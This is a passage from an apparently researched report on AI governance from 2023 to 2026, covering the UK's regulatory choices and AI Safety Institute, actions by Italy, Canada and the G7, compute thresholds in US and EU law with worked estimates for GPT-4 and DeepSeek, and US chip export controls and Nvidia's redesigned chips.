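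Much of the work survived the order's revocation. The companies' July commitments did not depend on the order, so it did not affect them. NIST had published its generative AI companion in July 2024 and kept it available. Trump's budget office rewrote the rules on federal agencies' own use of AI but kept the chief AI officers that Biden had told agencies to appoint. California's 2025 law on advanced models adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department had set up to test models, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

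The compulsory reports ended, but by 2026 the Trump administration wanted some of the same information. Gold reports in *'It feels like early COVID'* that the center announced on 5 May that it had early access to three of the country's most powerful models. The Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the administration was responding to the fast-growing abilities of new models, and the companies cooperated to avoid harsher measures.

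## The United Kingdom and other governments that changed course in 2023

The United Kingdom had no general AI law in 2023. On 29 March, two weeks after GPT-4's release, ministers published a white paper, a document that sets out a government's plans, often before it drafts a law. In it they explained why they would not introduce an AI law for the time being. By November they still held that position, but they had founded an institute to test the most advanced models for danger and had persuaded 28 countries to sign a declaration on AI risk.

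### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) rests on five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest a decision. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and finance, would apply the principles in their own fields without new powers. Ministers expected to later place regulators under a legal duty to have regard to the principles, unless experience showed this was unnecessary. A small government team would watch for new risks, but there would be no new AI regulator.

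Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that the framework "focuses on the context in which AI is deployed". She gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice. The European Commission had also based its 2021 proposal on the belief that AI's risks depend on how it is used.

British officials wrote that large language models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", and that a defect in a foundation model could quickly spread to every product built on it. Their research had found that many regulators lacked technical expertise in AI. They also noted that scientists disagreed about how foundation models work, what risks they pose and "even the extent of their capabilities". The officials concluded that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory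 action".

Ministers had two reasons for choosing voluntary principles over a statute. They thought that making developers answer for whatever other companies did with their models would hamper innovation, whereas France had taken the opposite position in the EU negotiations a year earlier. They were also uncertain, and could revise principles faster than a statute. This second argument is reasonable for a government that knows little, as long as it improves its feedback. In March 2023, though, the feedback was mostly still planned, and ministers had yet to set up the monitoring team. They mentioned requiring developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but only as an example, and asked the public whether measuring compute would be useful.

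### A taskforce that changed its purpose

The government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce on 13 March, in an update to its foreign and defence strategy. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day, so GPT-4 can't have prompted the announcement, although ChatGPT may have. In April ministers gave the taskforce £100 million. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, its job was to speed up the development of the country's own capability in foundation models. The money was for computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months.

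In June the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* gave the same taskforce a different priority, with safety research a key focus in the months before an international summit. Hogarth, an investor, had warned in a newspaper essay that April about a race towards "God-like AI". The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells noted on a blog that the two announcements were less than two months apart.

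On 7 September ministers renamed the Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. They told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. In its first progress report, published the same day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to run the technical tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework".

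The taskforce's changing purpose is the best evidence that British officials changed their view of foundation models. In April they treated the models mainly as a technology the country needed more of, and by September as a danger that needed independent measurement. They had already used the phrase "safe AI" in April, so the change was in their priorities.

### What moved the prime minister

The change was under way by 24 May, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The taskforce would now also "advance approaches to AI safety". The government defended the white paper in the same statement as deliberately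 agile.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the meeting, citing two people with knowledge of it. After some polite talk about the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. The dates do not quite fit, because the one-sentence statement matching that description came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The executives may have signed it earlier and Sunak may have seen a copy, or the two people may have confused separate events. Either way, existential risk was on the agenda before the statement became public, so its publication can only have strengthened a concern that Sunak already had.

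Sunak openly attributed the concern to AI researchers, telling a technology conference in London on 12 June that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us." Hayward's *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* (2023), published in the New Statesman the next day, traced the shift to scientists' apocalyptic warnings and public panic about ChatGPT, after which officials had begun telling journalists that they would take a harder line. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) also links Sunak's announcement of the summit in June to the extinction statement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, responded to the government's consultation on the white paper at about this time, and its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* observed that a lot had happened in AI since March.

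Matt Clifford, an investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, gave a UK Parliament committee a slightly different emphasis. He described 18 months of extraordinary investment and very powerful systems, "things like ChatGPT", that consumers and businesses could already use. Clifford had known of the technology earlier than most people in government. *Matt Clifford*, an Observer profile (Clarke, 2025), reports that Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, demonstrated ChatGPT to him in the summer of 2022, and that Clifford asked it for a dialogue between God and the pope.

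Clifford helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023. He told TIME that governments have protocols for communicating with each other but until that year had none for OpenAI and Anthropic. The May meeting gave British officials a way to communicate with the companies, but it also made them dependent on what the companies chose to tell them.

GPT-4 probably influenced Sunak mostly through other people. He justified his concern by citing developers' fears about future models, and those developers had seen GPT-4 long before he could. The Future of Life Institute's March letter called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

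National ambition also contributed. Ministers had written in the white paper that Britain could "lead the global conversation" on foundation models and that leaving the EU had freed it to choose its own approach. Hosting a summit served that ambition without any new law, and alarm about AI explains why the summit was about safety better than it explains why Britain wanted to host it.

### Access to the models, and Bletchley Park

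At the meeting in May, Sunak persuaded each of the three companies to let the taskforce test new models before release. They agreed on "early or priority access" without settling what it meant. According to TIME, officials then asked for the model weights, but the companies refused, partly because other governments would have wanted the same. It soon became clear that the tests could run through an ordinary chat interface. The government dropped the request, and officials privately conceded it had been a mistake. They also worried that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests.

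The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November and opened with demonstrations by the taskforce. The AI Safety Institute later described it as a major success at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI "poses significant risks". The EU signed too. According to the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, a more concrete result was an agreement between several governments and developers that developers would submit models for governments to test. The agreement was voluntary and did not include China.

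At the summit, Sunak also made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The institute would have priority access to a new supercomputer, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its mission, according to the government's *AI Safety Institute* overview, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

Sunak had explained a week earlier why he would go no further. In Quartz's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI*, he asks how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Ministers had made the same argument in March, but now an organisation was working to improve that understanding. That autumn, American officials could demand reports but not check them, while the British institute could examine a model itself if the developer allowed it.

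### No AI statute by the end of 2026

The government responded to the consultation on its AI white paper in February 2024. Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) noted that ministers were considering "targeted binding measures" for the most advanced general-purpose AI, but with so many caveats that little had changed in ten months. Labour won the general election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It repeated the promise in its first legislative programme but did not introduce a bill. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

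In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both houses, concluded that existing laws were inadequate. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that no regulator can test an AI system before its release or stop the release, that the institute has no statutory power, and that developers work with it voluntarily. British law mostly applies when somebody uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. Officials had described this gap in 2023. In its full report, the committee calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asks for a single regulator and an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems.

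Ministers replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had reported in October that they were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks to address.

Ten days after that reply, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) attributes his alarm to AI company leaders and to the institute, which had briefed him that AI might soon be developed with little human involvement. Models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to use Britain's G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain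 prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, when asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. The government has no timetable for a bill.

Burnham's response closely resembles Sunak's. Both prime ministers spoke to the heads of the same companies and then sought an international agreement before a British law. The main difference is that Burnham had his own source of information, the institute, in addition to the companies.

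### Italy, Canada and the G7

Other governments reacted to ChatGPT with an enforcement order, a draft amendment and a voluntary code.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, could already enforce the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 30 March 2023, the day after the British white paper, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, had not told the people concerned, and did not check users' ages. It also cited false statements by ChatGPT about people and a recent breach that had exposed some subscribers' payment details. None of these complaints depended on how capable the model was. The Garante already knew the problem from a smaller chatbot, Replika, which it had acted against in February. OpenAI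 blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022, would have regulated "high-impact" systems and left the definition of that term to later regulations. In the autumn of 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, proposed amendments that would have required developers of general-purpose systems to assess and reduce risks before release and make AI-generated content identifiable. He also launched an interim voluntary code for companies. A parliamentary committee was still working through the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had the session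 of Parliament ended, which killed the bill. The amendments corrected much the same mistake as Article 28b of the European Parliament's text, but they never became law.

The G7, a forum of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, cannot pass laws. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders called for talks on generative AI, which became known as the Hiroshima AI Process. On 30 October they published the principles that France, Germany and Italy would soon invoke in Brussels, along with a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The code recommends that developers test models before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish what the models can and cannot do, and protect the model weights. Much of it resembles the promises that American companies had made to the White House in July.

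Each government largely used the tools it already had, but this does not fully explain their different responses. Every data protection authority in the EU could enforce the GDPR, but only Italy's, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT, while others opened inquiries or joined a shared taskforce. Concerns also differed. The Garante was worried about people's personal data, and Canadian ministers about a product that did not fit their bill's categories. Sunak was worried mainly about models that nobody had yet built, and he had no regulator with power over such models and no agreed test for them.

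## How compute thresholds put GPT-4's scale into law

In 2023 there was no agreed test for dangerous models, but officials writing rules for the most advanced ones had to specify which models the rules covered. The US and the EU both used training compute. The American order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that any model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, roughly twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one.

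Biden's officials wanted early notice of models that did not yet exist. The EU's negotiators were considering a threshold of 10^26 in November 2023, but days before the deal they cut it to 10^25 so that the heavier duties would cover GPT-4 as well as its successors. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains the lower figure as a way "to capture the most advanced models". It does not name GPT-4, but few other models fit that description. Of the models on Epoch's list, developers had announced only four by the day of the political agreement: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2, from the start-up Inflection.

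### Why lawmakers counted operations

Officials would rather have measured what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists or know how many users it will have before its release. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the developer works out the total compute before starting. Developers can therefore notify the Commission before training is finished, as the AI Act requires. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for measuring compute. They point out that early notice also lets a developer protect the weights from theft during training.

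Compute is also hard to disguise. With a given training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, whereas it might lower the model's benchmark score without giving up much real ability. A company that rents out chips can confirm how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or code. This check does not work for developers such as Google that train on their own chips.

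Most universities and start-ups would also stay below both thresholds, because training runs that large cost too much for them. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and left out salaries and experiments. The Commission estimates that the smaller run costs tens of millions of euros.

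Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Researchers have found that a model's average penalty for wrong predictions falls in a regular way as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws. A lower penalty usually comes with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. None of these links is exact, and the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warned against using it directly for high-stakes decisions.

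Regulators use such filters in other fields too. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. Both AI rules mostly worked this way, since the American order only required reports and developers can contest the EU's presumption.

The case for a compute threshold was weaker for models trained mainly on biological sequences, for which the American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general models, and the quality of their data matters more. Heim and Koessler doubted that a compute threshold suited them, because there was little evidence of scaling laws in biology and a low threshold could cover many laboratories.

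### Two ways to estimate training compute

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method is the familiar product of chips, speed and time, corrected for utilisation:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend much of their time waiting for data.

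Unconfirmed reports in 2023 said that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s, each rated at 312 trillion operations per second, for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of that speed. Taking 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, gives

25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × (8.2 × 10^6) × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

Epoch also based its estimate on hardware and training time, and labels it low-precision. If the chips had reached only a sixth of their rated speed, the total would be just above the EU threshold.

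The second method starts from the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the model learns to predict. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter in use and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it needs only two numbers, which developers who publish their weights often disclose.

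Where neither method is possible, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error it lists was for DeepSeek-V2, an earlier DeepSeek model, where Epoch's estimate was 4.6 times the true compute. DeepSeek had reached scores that typically took other developers several times as much compute.

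### DeepSeek-V3 and R1 in operations

DeepSeek built R1 from a model called DeepSeek-V3, which it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation, an easy mistake, would give 6 × 10^25 and put V3 well inside the EU's upper tier. A rough check against the hardware suggests the lower total is plausible. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would mean that each chip averaged 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second. The chips, Nvidia H800s, are rated at about three times that speed for 16-bit numbers and six times for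 the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used in much of the work.

| Model or threshold | Operations | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens |
| **EU presumption of systemic risk** | **10^25** | AI Act |
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's announcement |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and duration |
| **US reporting duty, 2023–2025** | **10^26** | Executive Order 14110 |
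| Grok-3 (xAI, February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware and duration |

Turning V3 into R1 took little additional compute. DeepSeek had the model write out solutions to problems whose answers a program could check, then adjusted the parameters to favour the methods that had worked. The company later said this stage took about 147,000 chip-hours, some 5% of what V3 had taken. This stage would have needed twice V3's entire compute to bring the total past 10^25 operations.

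The outcome would have been similar if another company had built R1 from V3's published weights. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. For V3, that is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, many times what R1's reasoning training used.

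The computation R1 performs when people use it does not count toward the legal thresholds, although much of its ability comes from it. R1 may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 7.4 × 10^10, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^14. A billion such answers would need less than a quarter of V3's training compute. Longer reasoning therefore takes little compute compared with training, and it can turn a wrong answer into a right one without moving the model closer to a threshold.

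### Objections and replies

Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold lets through ever more capable models. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the limited role of thresholds as a filter, and that they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. V3 is a hard case for them because, in DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than ten times as many as V3.

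Nobody can say in advance whether a compute threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller companies, which is a reason to raise it. Officials would also want to raise it if tests showed that the models just above it were harmless.

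Compute thresholds can also miss distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's answers and gain much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. A recital to the AI Act partly addresses this by counting computation used for synthetic data and fine-tuning towards the total. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, because fine-tuning in 2024 usually added about 1%, and at most 14% in ordinary cases, and measuring every modified version would be a burden. Developers have since put much more compute into reasoning training, so the recital's wider count is now the better choice. Still, generating the answers may take little compute, so counting it won't necessarily bring a distilled model over the 10^25 threshold. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly by also covering models distilled from a very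 large one if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million.

The hardest objection to answer is that training-compute thresholds do not count the computation a model uses when it runs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still considers thresholds a simple if imprecise way to pre-select models for capability tests and reporting. *Beyond Training* (2026) agrees that they are a useful pre-screen, but finds that they miss a whole class of highly capable deployments and do not govern what happens after training. It adds that even the most detailed technical defence of the EU threshold covers only training and leaves enforcement at the point of use as an open problem. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the same model can be weak or strong depending on how long its operator lets it run.

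The EU's compute threshold is only one way into the upper tier. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 based on its test results, number of users, scalability or access to tools. A Commission spokesman quoted in 2025 by the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed to this power, conceding that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute and that the threshold should be adjusted and supplemented with benchmarks. But designating models this way gives up the main advantage of compute, since the Commission can judge test results or user numbers only after a model is trained or released. R1's weights were already public by the time anyone outside DeepSeek could test it.

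The American order had no designation power, but it let the Commerce Department change the technical conditions for reporting. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model also depended on dangerous abilities.

### How many models pass the thresholds

By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and a further 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Besides models from the leading American developers, the list includes models from ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and two from Mistral. Epoch counts R1 and V3 as a single model, which is not on the list.

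The compute used for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier covers models a tenth of the frontier's size after 20 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released a month after Trump revoked the order that would have required reports on it. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The projections count only public, prominent models. Epoch expects that regulators will have to either deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

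Despite this, the threshold of 10^26 operations remains in American state law. California's 2025 law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and New York's law on frontier developers uses the same figure. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so small companies are exempt from them even as chips get cheaper. The state's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

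In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and other experts also favoured a revision, and the Commission was to brief governments on its plans in September. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November did not change the threshold. *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reports that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Apple, Amazon and Google, complained about the "outdated compute threshold".

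The threshold is outdated if the EU meant it to cover only the most advanced models, as the Act's wording suggests. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a group that changes as the frontier moves. On that reading, the number went out of date within about two years of the deal, before the Commission could enforce the duties attached to it. If the EU instead meant to cover every model able to do what GPT-4 could do in 2023, the threshold is not outdated just because dozens of models now qualify, since a dangerous ability does not become safer when more companies have it.

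Raising the threshold would drop most models of GPT-4's size from the upper tier and leave R1 even further below it. The Commission would then depend more on its power to designate individual models. In February 2026, however, it dropped the criteria for designation from its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which summarizes the same internal document, lists a review of the compute threshold among the remaining priorities. By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens more models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

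The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final version of the November 2025 amendments, changes Articles 50 and 56 of the AI Act but not Article 51, which contains the threshold. In September, *Beyond Training* still gave the EU's threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations.

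## US chip export controls from October 2022 to January 2025

The United States uses export controls to keep the fastest AI chips out of China. BIS issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It revised them in October 2023, in December 2024 and twice in January 2025, mostly in response to what chip companies and smugglers had done.

### The doctrine of the lead

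Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind it in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He named computing as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. The United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead. Sullivan thought this was no longer enough for basic technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, in which the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also argued that controls could wear an adversary down over time, and said that sanctions had led Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment.

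Under the earlier, narrower policy, the United States refused a sale to China if the item was likely to serve a military purpose or if the sale would endanger America's advantage, according to *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), a critique from the Washington think tank CNAS. Sullivan made it a goal in itself to keep that advantage as large as possible.

The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gives somewhat different reasons. It says China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. Officials also doubted that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones, because under China's policy of "military-civil fusion" companies and the armed forces share technology. They therefore restricted chips by speed, whoever the buyer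 was, and told licensing staff to presume that most applications should be denied. Preventing particular uses is a different goal from keeping a large lead, and a control can achieve one without the other.

Both goals depended on the United States being able to restrict China's supply of high-end chips. *United States Announces Export Controls*, a legal note on the new rule, gives two reasons to think it could: every high-end chip in the world had some connection to the United States, and China had no equally good substitutes. The rule covered many chips that foreign factories made with American technology, so it could block sales by a Taiwanese manufacturer as well as by an American seller. BIS later described the restricted goods as "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make.

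Critics thought the controls would undermine the second ground. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, sets out their argument that Chinese chip designers had lagged behind Nvidia because they had few customers, and that a ban would give them Nvidia's Chinese customers. The October rule partly met this objection by also restricting the equipment for making advanced chips, which would leave Chinese designers with too few factories to make chips for those customers.

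### Two tests, and a chip had to meet both

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two tests. One was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, counting traffic in both directions.

The other test set a limit of 4,800 on processing performance. Exporters calculated a chip's performance by multiplying the trillions of operations it could perform per second by the bit length of each operation, which is the number of binary digits in the numbers it handles. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A chip reached the limit with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. BIS named this measure total processing performance (TPP) in 2023.

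Nvidia's A100, the type of chip on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's total processing performance (TPP) is 4% over the limit, and its links run at exactly the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Officials seem to have set both thresholds based on the A100. Its successor, the H100, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800.

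The link test made technical sense because the thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave the processors idle. The test also spared gaming graphics cards, some of which have fast processors but no chip-to-chip links.

### The A800 and H800

Officials expected the rule to set China back by years. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), which draws on interviews with people in government and industry, reports that they thought Chinese customers would have to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They realised Nvidia might design a chip that passed one test and failed the other, but assumed this would take several years, as chip design usually does.

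The US officials who wrote the October 2022 controls did not know that advanced chips contain tiny electrical fuses. Manufacturing defects are so common in these chips that designers build in spare components, and blowing a fuse after manufacture switches off a faulty part and saves the rest of the chip. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections to other chips without reducing their processing speed, and sold the result in China as the A800.

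On 8 November, a month after the rule, Euronews (2022) carried a Reuters report on Nvidia's A800, whose chip-to-chip links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter. A spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. This mattered because the rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" faster links, so a software limit might not have been enough. Fortune (2023) put the revenue at stake for Nvidia in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

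Nvidia made the H800 by slightly redesigning the H100, cutting the speed of its links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400 but keeping the same total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. That was more than three times the processing limit, but Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 because a chip was exempt if it fell below either the processing limit or the link-speed limit. According to CSIS, the H800 and A800 were close enough to the original chips that there was little large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the year to October 2023 were more than $9 billion, although that includes chips for other purposes.

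The officials were right about the chips on sale in October 2022 but wrong about how fast Nvidia could change them, which is the part of a process model that is hardest to check from outside. A company or trade group commenting on the rule complained that BIS had not asked for public comments first, even though the government did not fully understand many aspects of commercial supply chains. The fuses are an example, but an earlier consultation might not have revealed them, since the company that knew most about them had a lot to gain by keeping quiet.

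Former officials told CSIS that the flaw was clear inside the government by December 2022, but BIS did not correct it until ten months later. In the meantime, Chinese buyers could purchase nearly the best chips in the world. BIS had defended its haste in 2022 by arguing that a shorter delay, of six months, would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers.

### October 2023 and performance density

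On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the revision. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it wrote that it had "learned" that other chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the link test (National Law Review, 2023), so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough to bring a chip under control, and the A800 and H800 were now covered. In reply to a question about link speed, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter", but the new text of the control does not contain it.

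A limit on TPP alone would have been easy to evade with smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100's design into four. Each quarter would have had a TPP of about 3,950, under the limit, and a customer could have bought four times as many. BIS blocked this with a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. A chip with a quarter of the H100's TPP and a quarter of its area would have the same density. To get a low density, a company has to use a lot of expensive silicon for little processing power.

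The slower the chip, the higher the density that BIS allowed:

| TPP of a data-centre chip | Controlled if its density is |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any figure |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | not controlled |

Chips in the middle two bands with a density below 5.92 faced milder controls. Exporters could ship them to China after notifying BIS if officials raised no objection within 25 days. Chips for ordinary computers were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800.

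BIS also made a routine correction to its processing measure after exporters who had tried to apply the 2022 rule pointed out that it did not specify what counted as an "operation". Two engineers could therefore reach different totals for the same chip. The new definition counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as manufacturers' data sheets do.

Press reports had shown Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS also extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Officials would normally approve exports to most of the added countries, so the aim there was to see where chips went. BIS did not restrict renting chips over the internet, and only asked cloud companies for their views on checking customers' identities.

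The US revised its chip controls in 2023 mainly because companies had redesigned chips to comply with the 2022 rules, and secondly because chips were being diverted through other countries. AI models played a smaller part. In its 2022 statement of purpose, BIS described AI as a tool for processing data, planning operations and surveillance. A year later it named "large dual-use AI foundation models", so the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had at least changed how officials described the danger. But Nvidia's redesigned A800 was in the news three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and BIS would have had reason to restrict such chips without either release.

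### The H20

Nvidia responded with the H20, which it based on the H100 with most of the processing switched off. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's TPP of 2,368 was just under 2,400, so its density limit was 3.2. It had the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9. That was below the limit, and the chip needed no licence. At a TPP of 2,400, the limit would have dropped to 1.6, which the H20 would have far exceeded. A chip with the H20's TPP but an area below 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2) would also have been too dense, so the H20's large and mostly idle piece of silicon kept it within the limit.

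| Chip | TPP | Links (gigabytes per second) | Density | Under control, 2022 rule | Under control, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
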